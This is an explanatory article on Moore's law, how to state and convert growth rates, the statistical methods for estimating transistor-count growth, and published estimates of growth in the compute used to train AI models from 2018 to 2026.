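# Measuring the annual growth of AI compute and performance and comparing it with Moore's law

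## Moore's law and the ways of stating a growth rate

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. A transistor is a tiny electronic switch, and a chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries many of them and their wiring. The law is named after Gordon Moore, who co-founded the chip maker Intel. It describes a trend in one industry and is not a law of physics, but the trend lasted for decades and became the usual standard of fast technical progress. People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) often compare growth in their field with it. For example, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reports that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, compared with the 7-fold growth that doubling every two years would have given.

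A comparison of AI growth with Moore's law depends on what one takes Moore's law to describe and on the unit used to state the growth rate.

### What Moore claimed

Moore (1965) wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* to persuade readers that chips would make electronics cheap. Chips were expensive at the time, and Moore recalled in a conversation transcribed by Microprocessor Report (2005) that only the military could afford them.

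Moore based his argument on how the cost per component changes with the number of components on a chip. Adding components (transistors, resistors and the like) at first lowers the cost of each one, because the same piece of silicon in the same package holds more of them. Past some point the cost per component rises again, because a more complex chip is more likely to contain a flaw and be scrapped. Moore put the number of components per chip that minimized this cost at 50 in 1965, observed that it had grown by "roughly a factor of two per year", and expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975.

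Moore had only five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. His round figures are also slightly inconsistent. Ten doublings from 50 give 51,200, and reaching 65,000 requires starting from about 64. In Scientific American's 1997 interview *Gordon E. Moore*, he gave the starting point as about 60 and said that the precision "wasn't even important for the argument I was trying to make".

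Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, found that the yearly doubling had held and broke the growth down by source. Doubling every year from 1959 to 1975 gives a rise of about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", which largely meant filling space that earlier designs had wasted. Little wasted space remained, so he expected only one more factor of four from this source. He expected chip size and line width to keep improving as before, and forecast that growth would slow to about a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. Chip size and line width alone had given a 640-fold rise in 16 years, which is 1.50× a year or a doubling about every 21 months, so "two years" was a slightly cautious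 rounding.

Moore correctly forecast the slower growth rate, but the slowdown came earlier than he expected. He had assumed that charge-coupled devices, a very dense kind of memory chip, would sustain the old pace for a few more years. They failed as memories because natural background radiation corrupted them, and Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, found that the slowdown came almost at once. Mollick also noticed that the 1975 graph has no chips from 1965 to 1968. Moore later explained that hardly any product of those years came close to the potential limit. His curve therefore shows the most complex chips the industry could sensibly make, and the average chip on sale lay below it.

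The 1975 rate, a doubling every two years, best deserves the name "Moore's law" and is the natural reference for any comparison. It equals growth of 1.41×, or 41%, a year.

### Where the 18 months came from

The 18-month doubling time given in many books and articles came from the Intel executive David House. Moore told Scientific American, "I never said 18 months", and credited House at a chip conference in 2003. According to Kanellos (2003), in *Moore's Law to rule for another decade*, House had pointed out that Moore's revised rate would make computer performance double every 18 months. Performance could grow faster than the transistor count because smaller transistors also switched faster. An 18-month doubling is 1.59× a year, so House's figure implies that the extra speed added about 12% a year. Kanellos added that House "came close", since computer power was then doubling about every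 20 months.

eWeek, reporting a Moore keynote at the same conference, attached House's 18 months to the number of transistors. That account also dates Moore's revision to 1985, ten years late, and it leaves no reason for House to have departed from Moore's figure. Kanellos's version is the better one.

The comparison between AI and Moore's law depends on whether Moore's law is taken to mean doubling every 18 or 24 months. OpenAI's analysis originally used 18 months, which gave 12-fold growth over the period; AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* preserves that wording. OpenAI later changed the text to two years and 7-fold growth. The figure for AI stayed at 300,000-fold, so the ratio of AI growth to Moore's law growth rose from 25,000 to about 43,000.

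### Transistor count, speed and cost

House's version describes a different quantity from Moore's, which is the deeper source of confusion. People now use "Moore's law" for trends in the number of transistors on a chip, the speed of computing and its cost.

In the strict sense, Moore's law is about transistor counts. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) points out that the count itself matters little to computer users. They care about speed and cost, which for a long time improved along with the count, so it was easy to treat all three as the same thing.

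Transistor count and computing speed never grew at quite the same rate. Intel's 486 processor, one of Mollick's examples, ran at 20 million instructions per second in 1989, and an improved 1991 model ran at 41 million with the same number of transistors. Our World in Data gives a doubling of computing capacity every 1.5 years from 1975 to 2009, which matches House's rate rather than Moore's. The link between count and speed weakened in the mid-2000s. Until then, shrinking a transistor also made it faster, a relation engineers call Dennard scaling. Afterward, as Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future* explains, chips kept gaining transistors, but heat stopped the transistors from getting faster as they shrank. People also dispute whether the transistor count has continued to grow at the same pace since then.

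Moore's 1965 article also discussed cost. He expected the cost per component to fall to a tenth in five years, or by 37% a year. Components per dollar would then grow 1.58× a year, doubling every 18 months. Moore never stated this 18-month rate himself, and it did not come from House. Intel's *Press Kit* now defines the law as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost". Economists tend to measure the law by prices, as *Measuring Moore's Law* does with memory chips and processors. PC Gamer's *OpenAI boss suggests there's the equivalent of Moore's law for AI* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, compared the falling price of using AI with Moore's law, though the law in its strict sense does not include price.

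"Moore's law" is also used even more loosely to mean accelerating technology in general. Soft Machines calls this unhelpful because there are many technologies, and some of them are stagnating at any given time. This use is useless for measurement because it specifies no quantity or rate.

### Units for the computing behind AI

A current AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the model does well on its task. Most of this work is arithmetic on floating-point numbers, which a computer stores as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation (6.02 × 10²³). One addition or multiplication of two such numbers is one floating-point operation, or FLOP.

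A FLOP is a unit of work, as a kilometre is a unit of distance, and the matching unit of speed is the FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train one model, so it corresponds to distance rather than speed. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day, and a thousand such chips perform about 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days. A developer who wants ten times that total can wait for chips that are ten times as fast, buy ten times as many chips, or run them for ten times as long. Moore's law bears on the chips themselves but doesn't limit how many a developer can buy.

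Our World in Data writes "FLOPS" for computing speed, while others write "FLOPs" for a total number of operations, so only the case of the last letter distinguishes the two. In 2018 OpenAI used the petaflop/s-day, which is 10¹⁵ operations per second for one day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Despite the "per second" in its name, this unit measures an amount of computation, just as a kilowatt-hour measures an amount of energy.

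### Converting one growth rate into another

A steady growth rate can appear in five forms, and any one of them fixes the other four. Let *m* be the yearly multiple, the number by which the quantity multiplies in a year. Then:

- percentage growth per year = (*m* − 1) × 100
- doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 / log *m*
- orders of magnitude (OOM) per year = log₁₀ *m*
- continuous rate per year = ln *m*

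An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The natural logarithm, ln, has base e, which is about 2.718. The continuous rate is the rate that would produce the same yearly multiple if growth compounded at every instant. A doubling time of *T* months gives a yearly multiple of *m* = 2^(12/*T*), and a continuous rate *r* gives *m* = e^*r*.

| Rate | Yearly multiple | Growth per year | Doubling time | OOM per year | Continuous rate |
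|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 24 months | 1.41× | 41% | 24 months | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Doubling every 18 months | 1.59× | 59% | 18 months | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Doubling every 12 months | 2× | 100% | 12 months | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| 2.5× a year | 2.5× | 150% | 9.1 months | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 5× a year | 5× | 400% | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 1.61 |
| 10× a year | 10× | 900% | 3.6 months | 1.00 | 2.30 |

Different groups state growth rates in different forms, so two published rates often need converting before they can be compared. OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or grew about 11.5× a year. *Training compute of frontier AI models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, gives a much slower rate of 4.2× a year for the period after 2018, equivalent to doubling about every 5.8 months.

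The logarithmic forms are convenient because they can be added. When several causes of growth act together, their OOMs are summed, whereas their multiples have to be multiplied. In Moore's 1975 account, the factors of 20, 32 and 100 are 1.3, 1.5 and 2.0 OOM, which sum to 4.8 OOM, or roughly the 65,000-fold rise he set out to explain. OOMs can also be added across years, so three years at 0.70 OOM a year make 2.1 OOM, or about 125-fold. Percentages can't be added in either case. Three years of 400% annual growth make a total increase of 12,400%, not 1,200%.

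Slightly rounding a growth rate or doubling time can also produce a large difference over a long period. Soft Machines describes computer power from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s as growing 50% a year, "doubling every two years", but at 50% a year it doubles in 20.5 months. Over twenty years, doubling every two years gives a factor of 1,024, while 50% annual growth gives about 3,300.

### Two common slips

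Growth of "5× a year" is 400% growth, though people often read it as 500%. A quantity that grows by 500% ends at 6× its starting value, because the increase is added to the original amount. Over three years, the mistake turns 125-fold growth into 216-fold. Ordinary English encourages it, because "five times as much" and "five times more" sound alike, and a careful reader can take the second to mean six times as much. The mistake is rare with Moore's law, where it would mean reading 1.41× a year as 141% growth. It becomes tempting only when the multiples are whole numbers well above one, as they usually are for AI.

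The other mistake is to read a regression slope as an annual percentage, which is harder to spot because the regression itself is correct. The standard way to estimate a growth rate is log-linear regression, which fits a straight line to the logarithm of the quantity over time. With natural logarithms, the slope of that line is the continuous growth rate. When growth is slow, the slope nearly equals the annual percentage. A slope of 0.03, for example, means growth of 3.05% a year, so an economist can safely treat the two as the same. As growth speeds up, the difference becomes too large to ignore.

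Mollick's article reports that the density of memory chips improved by 31% a year, "or a doubling around every 26 months". Density would take about 31 months to double at 31% a year, but just under 27 months at a continuous rate of 0.31 a year. The second figure is close to the article's, so the 31% is most likely a continuous rate (the slope of the natural log of density over time) written as a percentage. A doubling every 26 months is growth of 38% a year.

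Reporting the slope of a natural-log fit as a percentage understates annual growth. The error is small for transistor counts, where a two-year doubling comes out as 35% a year instead of 41%. It is much larger at 5× a year, which is close to recent estimates for training compute. The slope is then 1.61, and reporting it as 161% understates the true growth of 400% by more than half. A reader who takes the 161% at face value will compound it at 2.61× a year and expect 18-fold growth over three years instead of 125-fold.

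## Calculating an annual rate from transistor counts

A compound annual growth rate (CAGR) is a constant yearly percentage increase. The endpoint method calculates it from the first and last transistor counts in a series, while log-linear regression also uses the counts in between. The choice of chips often affects the result more than the choice of method.

### The endpoint method

For a starting value *Y*₀ and a final value *Y*ₙ that lie *n* years apart,

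CAGR = (*Y*ₙ / *Y*₀)^(1/*n*) − 1

*CPU DB* (Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, 2012) lists the Intel 4004, the first microprocessor on a single chip, with 2,300 transistors and dates it to November 1971. Blackwell, an AI processor that Nvidia released in 2024, has 208 billion transistors by Nvidia's own figure. The count therefore grew about 90.4 million-fold in 53 years. The 53rd root of 90.4 million is 1.413, so the count grew by an average of 41.3% a year, doubling every 24.1 months.

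This is almost exactly the rate Moore gave in 1975, but the calculation uses only two counts, so the result doesn't depend on how growth varied between them. If transistor counts had doubled every year for the first 26 years and then hardly changed for the next 27, the result would still be about 41%.

The two chips are also different kinds of processor. The 4004 is a central processing unit (CPU), a general-purpose processor, while Blackwell is a graphics processing unit (GPU), which performs the same operation on many numbers at once and therefore suits AI. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia's GPUs as among the largest chips ever manufactured, often as large as current technology permits. An annual growth rate calculated from these two chips therefore partly reflects the switch from a small CPU to a GPU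 of nearly the maximum size.

Blackwell got past the size limit by joining two dies, each a single piece of silicon cut from a larger wafer. Some earlier Nvidia GPUs, such as the K80, also had more than one die, but a fairly slow switch connected the dies. Blackwell's have a much faster link, and Del Sozzo and colleagues treat the pair as one GPU. That is reasonable for measuring what a buyer gets, but less so for measuring progress in manufacturing, because adding a second die doubles the count without making any transistor smaller. Ending the series with a single die's 104 billion transistors gives growth of 39.5% a year.

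The table below adds two more variants. One dates Blackwell by its announcement in March 2024. The other ends at a processor that Cerebras built from an entire wafer in 2019.

| From the Intel 4004 to | Transistors | Years | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell, both dies | 208 billion | 53 | 41.3% | 24.1 months |
| Blackwell, one die | 104 billion | 53 | 39.5% | 25.0 months |
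| Blackwell, both dies, by announcement date | 208 billion | 52.3 | 41.9% | 23.8 months |
| Cerebras's wafer-sized processor | 1.2 trillion | 48 | 51.9% | 19.9 months |

The three Blackwell rows barely differ because taking a 53rd root shrinks any error in the counts. For the rate to fall to 30% a year, Blackwell would need only 2.5 billion transistors. The endpoint method is therefore fairly reliable for a long-run average, but it can't show whether the pace changed along the way. It is unreliable for averages over short spans. Counting two dies as one chip adds less than 2 percentage points a year over 53 years, but over five years it raises growth from 41% a year to 62%.

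### Log-linear regression

Regression fits the equation

ln *Y* = *a* + *bt*

where *t* is the year, *a* sets the height of the line and *b* is its slope. Constant growth appears as a straight line on this scale. The usual fitting method, ordinary least squares, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Its slope is

*b* = Σ(*t* − *t̄*)(ln *Y* − mean of ln *Y*) / Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²

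where *t̄* is the mean year. The slope is the continuous rate, which converts as before:

- CAGR = e^*b* − 1
- doubling time = ln 2 / *b*

Suppose a company releases a new top chip every two years, and the chips have 1, 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion transistors. The first four double every two years. The fifth has twice as many transistors as that trend would give, because it joins two dies. The natural logs of the counts in billions are 0, 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 3.47, and the release years lie −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 years from their mean. Multiplying each log by its year's distance from the mean and adding the results gives 16.6, and the squared distances add up to 40. The slope of the fitted line is therefore 16.6/40, or 0.416, which means growth of 51.6% a year and a doubling time of 1.67 years.

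The endpoint method gives 54.2% for the same five chips, and both methods give 41.4% without the fifth. Regression is less sensitive to the odd chip but is still affected considerably, because the formula gives the most weight to the years farthest from the middle. With fifty chips instead of five, one odd chip would hardly move the regression line, but the endpoint result would depend on it just as much as before.

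### Confidence intervals

The points never lie exactly on the line, so the slope is uncertain. Its standard error is

se(*b*) = *s* / √Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²

where *s* is the typical distance of the points from the line. A long window and little scatter both make the error small. For the five chips it is 0.040.

Most readers want the uncertainty of the growth rate or the doubling time, not of the slope. The delta method converts one into the other. It treats the curve e^*b* as a straight line over the short range in which *b* probably lies, so that a small error in *b* produces a proportional error in the result:

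- se(CAGR) = e^*b* × se(*b*)
- se(doubling time) = (ln 2 / *b*²) × se(*b*)

Del Sozzo and colleagues use these formulas to put 90% confidence intervals on their growth rates for GPUs. For the five chips, the standard error of the CAGR is 6.1 percentage points. With so few chips, a 90% interval extends 2.35 standard errors in each direction, from 37% to 66% a year. This range includes the 41% annual growth of a two-year doubling, so five chips are too few to distinguish this company's growth from that rate.

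The delta method always gives a symmetric interval, although an exponential curve stretches the upper side more than the lower. Converting each end of the interval for *b* gives 38% to 67%. The difference between the two methods is small here and shrinks as the sample grows.

The bootstrap avoids these formulas. One draws *n* chips at random from a list of *n* chips, allowing the same chip to be drawn more than once, then fits the line and records the growth rate. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 90% of the recorded rates forms the interval. The bootstrap makes no assumption about the shape of the scatter, but it needs a fair number of chips, because with only five, some draws would contain just one or two different years.

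Either method can give intervals that are too narrow if the chips aren't independent. Chips from the same year often share a manufacturing process and fall on the same side of the fitted line, so 18 chips from one year carry less information than 18 from different years. Clustering the standard errors by year corrects for this, as does a bootstrap that draws whole years instead of single chips.

*Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), an automated regression on Wikipedia's list of microprocessors from 1970 to 2026, estimates that transistor counts doubled every 2.12 years, or grew 39% a year. The 95% interval is 2.05 to 2.20 years with clustering by year and 2.05 to 2.21 without. A two-year doubling time falls just outside both intervals, and over 56 years the difference between 2 and 2.12 years compounds to a factor of three in transistor count.

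The interval reflects only how the chips on this list scatter around the line. It doesn't account for how the line might change with another list or another definition of a chip.

### Why a high R² does not show constant growth

R² is the share of the variation in ln *Y* that the fitted line accounts for, on a scale from 0 to 1. It depends on how large the scatter around the line is compared with the total variation in the series. Transistor counts have risen so much that almost any upward path gives a high R², so the value of 0.915 for The Stochastic Parrot's full series does not prove that growth was steady.

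R² can be high even when the growth rate changes. The imaginary industry that doubled its counts every year for 26 years and then stopped never grew at the rate of the fitted straight line, yet the line has an R² of 0.80. With a smaller change, such as growth of 41% a year from 1971 to 2010 and 25% a year from then until 2024, R² would still be above 0.99. The five chips in the example have an R² of 0.97, even though the last one broke the trend completely.

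A better check is to look at how far each point falls above or below the line, in chronological order. If growth is constant, the points scatter around the line without a pattern, whereas long runs on one side mean that the line has the wrong shape. Another check is whether a different curve fits better. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, examined transistors per unit of area on Intel processors from 1959 to 2013 and found the record consistent with an S-shaped curve in two phases, with a characteristic time of 9.5 years. An S-curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so on this reading density rose in bursts, which a straight line would average together with the lulls.

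A low R² can mislead as well. When The Stochastic Parrot splits its chips at 2009, the median year, R² drops from 0.88 in the earlier half to 0.35 in the later one. The site attributes the drop to the growing variety of products called processors, from phone chips to server modules with several dies. That is probably only part of the reason, because the later period is less than half as long as the earlier one and so has less growth for the line to explain. If the chips are spread evenly over each period, the shorter window and slightly lower slope would by themselves reduce R² to about 0.5, and greater scatter would account for the rest of the drop.

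### Choosing what to count

Two well-known series summarize each year differently. Our World in Data's *Moore's law* (2026) uses Karl Rupp's collection of microprocessor data and keeps only the highest transistor count for each year from 1971 to 2021. Koomey's *What's next for computing?* (2026) plots the geometric mean transistor count of each year's CPUs from 1975 to 2025, using a new database that Koomey compiled with colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The geometric mean of *n* values is the *n*th root of their product. Its log is the average of the values' logs, so it suits a log-linear fit and keeps one chip with a very high count from dominating the year.

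The largest chip and the geometric mean can give different growth rates even when nothing has changed in manufacturing. Suppose that one year's CPUs have 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion transistors, with a geometric mean of 2.8 billion. Two years later, every model's count has doubled, but makers have also added two small laptop chips with 1 billion transistors each. The largest chip's count has doubled in two years, in line with Moore's law, but the geometric mean has risen only to 3.2 billion, or 6% a year.

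A yearly maximum has the opposite weakness. One very expensive product can raise it, and an extreme product becomes more likely as makers release more models. Still, the maximum is closer to what Moore plotted, since his curve followed the most complex chips that made economic sense. That condition would exclude a processor like Cerebras's, which takes up a whole wafer, unless that were the cheapest way to buy transistors.

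Counting transistors per unit of area gives another rate. Danowitz and colleagues looked at the 25 years after Intel released its 80386 processor in 1985. The number of transistors on a processor grew 16,000-fold, or 47% a year. The area of a transistor shrank by a factor of almost 4,000, so the number that fit in a given area grew 39% a year. Doubling every two years is about 41% a year, so whether the period kept pace with Moore's law depends on which measure is used.

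Larger dies explain part of the gap. The 80386 measured 103 square millimetres, while Intel's Core i7 dies measured up to 296 by the time of the article. Designers also packed transistors more tightly until about 2005, using more layers of wiring and larger blocks of dense cache memory, but this kind of packing then loosened by roughly a factor of two. Moore had similarly split the growth in transistor counts into separate causes in 1975.

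Die areas are harder to find for the newest chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues could not obtain one for Blackwell Ultra, Nvidia's 2025 model, and note that the company's public documentation has become less thorough.

A chip's transistor count includes transistors that the buyer can't use. Large dies nearly always have some defects, so the design includes spare cores and the manufacturer disables the faulty ones. Nvidia's GH100 die, for example, has 18,432 small processing units called CUDA cores, but the products that contain it have 16,896 or 14,592 working ones. The disabled cores have a negligible effect on growth measured over decades, but comparing a full design with a product as sold can distort the growth calculated from one generation to the next.

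Errors in dates also matter most over short spans. Many series record only the calendar year, so two chips listed two years apart may have come out anywhere from just over one year to just under three years apart. Mixing announcement and delivery dates causes similar errors. Suppose a company announces two chips 24 months apart, and the second has twice as many transistors as the first. If the data give the announcement date for the first chip and the delivery date for the second, nine months after its announcement, growth appears to be 29% a year instead of 41%.

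The calculated rate also depends on which devices are included in the series. The Stochastic Parrot excludes a 2025 research processor with 5,931 transistors made of a material three atoms thick. Including it with commercial chips that have billions of transistors would make the count appear to collapse, even though the processor looks like rapid progress among chips of its own kind. *Chips in the Flatland* (2026), an article on atom-thin semiconductors, starts its series with a 115-transistor processor from 2017 and calculates that doubling every two years would lead to 1,840 transistors by 2025. Growth from 115 to 5,931 is 64% a year.

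### Has transistor growth slowed?

Koomey wrote in October 2026 that Moore's law is "definitely slowing" and that data through 2025 prove it. As evidence, Koomey graphs the yearly geometric means for CPUs alongside a regression line for the whole period and a line for a doubling every two years. MIT released its processor database on November 17. Koomey (2026), in *MIT processor database just released*, reports that the database is public and covers CPUs and GPUs, and that a journal is still reviewing a commentary article on it.

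Many people in the field would accept Koomey's conclusion even without the graph. *Chips in the Flatland* assumes that transistor scaling no longer follows Moore's law, and engineers and economists have pointed to physical limits for about a decade. One reason to expect slower growth is the limit on die size. For decades, the number of transistors per chip rose faster than transistors shrank, partly because dies grew. Once a die reaches the largest size the equipment can print, it can gain transistors only through higher density.

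The graph alone doesn't show whether growth has slowed, though. A regression line for the whole period has a single slope, so it can't show a change in the growth rate. If that slope is below Moore's, growth averaged less than 41% a year over the period. In a slowdown, the recent yearly means would rise more slowly than the earlier ones did. Even that could come partly from a changing mix of products, as with the small laptop chips in the example above.

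On the other side, an Our World in Data article states in its title that Moore's law has accurately predicted transistor counts over the last 50 years. Its series uses the largest chip of each year, and by that measure the claim is fair. But the series ends in 2021, so it doesn't cover the years most relevant to the dispute. The fit over 50 years could also be good even if growth slowed in the final decade, as the imaginary series with an R² above 0.99 shows.

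The Stochastic Parrot's regressions use transistor counts for individual processors, rather than yearly maxima or means. They include chips up to 2026 and test directly for a slowdown. The site is more a starting point than an authoritative source, but it publishes its method, so anyone can repeat the fit.

| Chips from | Number of chips | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
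| 1970–2026 | 247 | 2.12 years (2.05–2.20) | 39% |
| 1970–2009 | 123 | 2.08 years (1.95–2.23) | 40% |
| 2009–2026 | 124 | 2.44 years (1.96–3.24) | 33% |
| 2017–2026 | 76 | 1.87 years (1.51–2.44) | 45% |

Growth was slower after 2009 than before, but the intervals for the two halves overlap. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that non-overlapping intervals are enough to show a difference, but that two rates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. The proper test fits both halves in one regression, with an extra term for the change in slope. The Stochastic Parrot finds a change of −0.07 doublings a year, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to +0.03. If the true slope had not changed, an estimated change at least this large would occur about 16% of the time.

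The site correctly concludes that it can't confirm a slowdown, but the data don't rule one out, since the lower end of the interval corresponds to growth falling from 40% a year to 24%. With this much scatter, the test would detect a slowdown only if growth fell to about 30% a year or less. The apparent recovery in 2017–2026 is also uncertain, because its interval runs from 33% to 58% a year and the list for those years includes server modules that add transistors by adding dies.

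Both sides may therefore be right about different things. Koomey's series is evidence that the typical CPU has fallen behind Moore's rate. The case that growth hasn't slowed rests on the largest processors, and increasingly on counting everything in a package as one chip. The two sides probably agree on most of the underlying chip data, since the MIT database builds on Rupp's collection and the Stanford collection described by Danowitz and colleagues. The MIT database is now public, so someone could calculate the yearly maximum and geometric mean from the same chips, per die and per package, and compare the slopes before and after a year chosen in advance.

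Whether transistor counts still double every two years matters a good deal for the chip industry. At the post-2009 rate of 33% a year, the count grows about 17-fold in ten years, compared with 32-fold if it doubles every two years. The question matters less when Moore's law is used as a yardstick, because the two-year doubling stays fixed whether or not chips still keep up with it.

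## Measuring growth in the compute used to train AI models

Chip makers usually publish transistor counts, but AI developers rarely publish the training compute of their models, so outsiders have to estimate it. Many of these estimates could be wrong by a factor of two or three, but published growth rates differ mainly because they cover different models and years.

### Estimating one model's training compute

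One method is to count the arithmetic. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP, while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about twice as much arithmetic, another 4 FLOP. Hence

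training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where a token counts again each time the model passes over it. Epoch AI's table of notable models lists GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2020, at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. By this formula, that corresponds to about 300 billion tokens.

Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count when estimating training compute. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion for each token, and the table lists its training compute as 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all 235 billion would give almost eleven times as much.

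The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so large runs typically reach 30–50%, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*. Epoch prefers to count operations when it can, because developers often don't report utilization.

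OpenAI used both methods on AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. Training went through 1.2 million images 90 times, and each image took 0.75 billion multiply-adds, at 2 FLOP each. Multiplying by three to include the computation for adjusting the parameters gives 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. OpenAI gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷, probably because it rounded the inputs it published. The hardware method uses the speed and running time of the two GPUs that trained the model, which each had a peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s and ran for five to six days. Assuming 5.5 days and a utilization of 33% gives 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

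The close match is partly luck, because the 33% is an assumption. At 50%, the hardware estimate would be 7.5 × 10¹⁷. OpenAI's two methods differ by about 40% for a Google system that searched for good network designs. The production version of Google's translation system used between 100 and 1,000 times as much data as the published one, but in one pass instead of ten, so OpenAI included a guessed factor of 32 in its figure. OpenAI aimed only to be correct within a factor of two or three.

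Epoch AI labels each record in its database by how far off the compute estimate could be, with 90% confidence. "Confident" estimates are accurate to within a factor of 3, "likely" ones to within a factor of 10, and "speculative" ones to within a factor of about 30. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time. For Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* gives a figure inferred from benchmark scores. To make such an estimate, Epoch plots scores against compute for models with known compute, fits a curve, and finds the compute that matches the new model's scores. These estimates can't be used to test whether more compute improves scores, because they already assume that it does.

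Random errors have little effect on a trend fitted to hundreds of models, because errors in opposite directions largely cancel. They have more effect on a growth rate calculated from just two models. If the models are five years apart and the compute estimate for the later one is three times too high, true growth of 4× a year looks like 5×.

### Models without a published figure

Epoch's table runs to September 2025 but has no entry for OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 or Anthropic's Claude 4, all released that year. The largest training run in the table, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. That figure is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *Grok 4 training resources* notes that it draws largely on public statements by xAI, "which are often vague".

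Missing models distort the trend most when they used the most training compute of their time, because omitting them lowers the recent end of the trend. GPT-5 is probably not such a model, since Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* concludes that it used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released months earlier.

Like most estimates, that comparison counts only the final training run and not the experiments before it. Epoch thinks that GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The compute used in final runs can therefore level off while the total used to develop a model keeps growing.

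### Estimates from 2018 to 2026

OpenAI's 2018 analysis, by Amodei and Hernandez, covered 15 systems, chosen because they were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and were described in enough detail to estimate it. A line fitted to the data gave the 3.4-month doubling time. The endpoint method gives almost the same answer, 3.3 months, based on the 300,000-fold rise over the five years from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. An addendum on systems from 1959 to 2012 found that compute doubled about every two years, close to Moore's law.

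Growth then seemed to stop. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added newer models to OpenAI's graph and found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Staying on OpenAI's trend would have required a run with about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3's, costing $0.2–1.5 billion.

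Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected a much larger sample of 123 "milestone" systems. A system qualified through citations, historical importance, state-of-the-art results or important use, although for models from 2020 onward the choice was more subjective. To allow for errors in the estimates, they multiplied each one by a random factor between ½ and 2 in every bootstrap draw. They split the record into three trends:

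- From 1952 to 2010, compute doubled every 21.3 months. (The article's abstract rounds this to 20 months and its conclusion gives 18.)
- From 2010 to 2022, models of ordinary scale doubled every 5.7 months.
- From late 2015, a separate group of very large models doubled every 9.9 months.

By 2024 Epoch AI had 333 training compute estimates for notable models released since 2010, up from 98 in the 2022 analysis. It put recent growth at 4–5× a year, both for notable models and for frontier models, defined as those among the ten largest by training compute at release. A later fit to 428 notable models, with data to September 2025, gives 4.7× a year, though the headline above it gives 4.4×. The most recent figure, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard dated November 5, 2026, is 5× a year since 2020 for frontier language models, here meaning the top five. Epoch AI's summary of its research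 gives a 90% interval of 4–6× for this rate.

| Year of estimate | Sample | Window | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 15 well-known systems | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
| 2021 | Largest runs | 2018–2020 | over 24 months | under 1.4× |
| 2022 | 19 milestone systems | 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 1.5× |
| 2022 | 72 ordinary-scale systems | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
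| 2022 | 16 large-scale systems | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |
| 2024 | 333 notable models | 2010–2024 | 5.9 months | 4.1× |
| 2025 | 428 notable models | 2010–2025 | 5.4 months | 4.7× |
| 2026 | Top five language models | since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5× |

The dashboard also lists total growth since 2020 as about 10,000-fold. At 5× a year, compute would take 5.7 years to grow that much, but from January 2020 to November 2026 it would grow about 60,000-fold. The latest known models used to estimate the trend are therefore probably from 2025.

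### Why the estimates disagree

Sevilla and colleagues had 31 models from the years OpenAI covered, twice as many as OpenAI had. Training compute for these models doubled every 3.7 months, nearly the same rate OpenAI found, so OpenAI's small sample didn't distort its estimate. The estimate described those years well, and the trend changed afterward.

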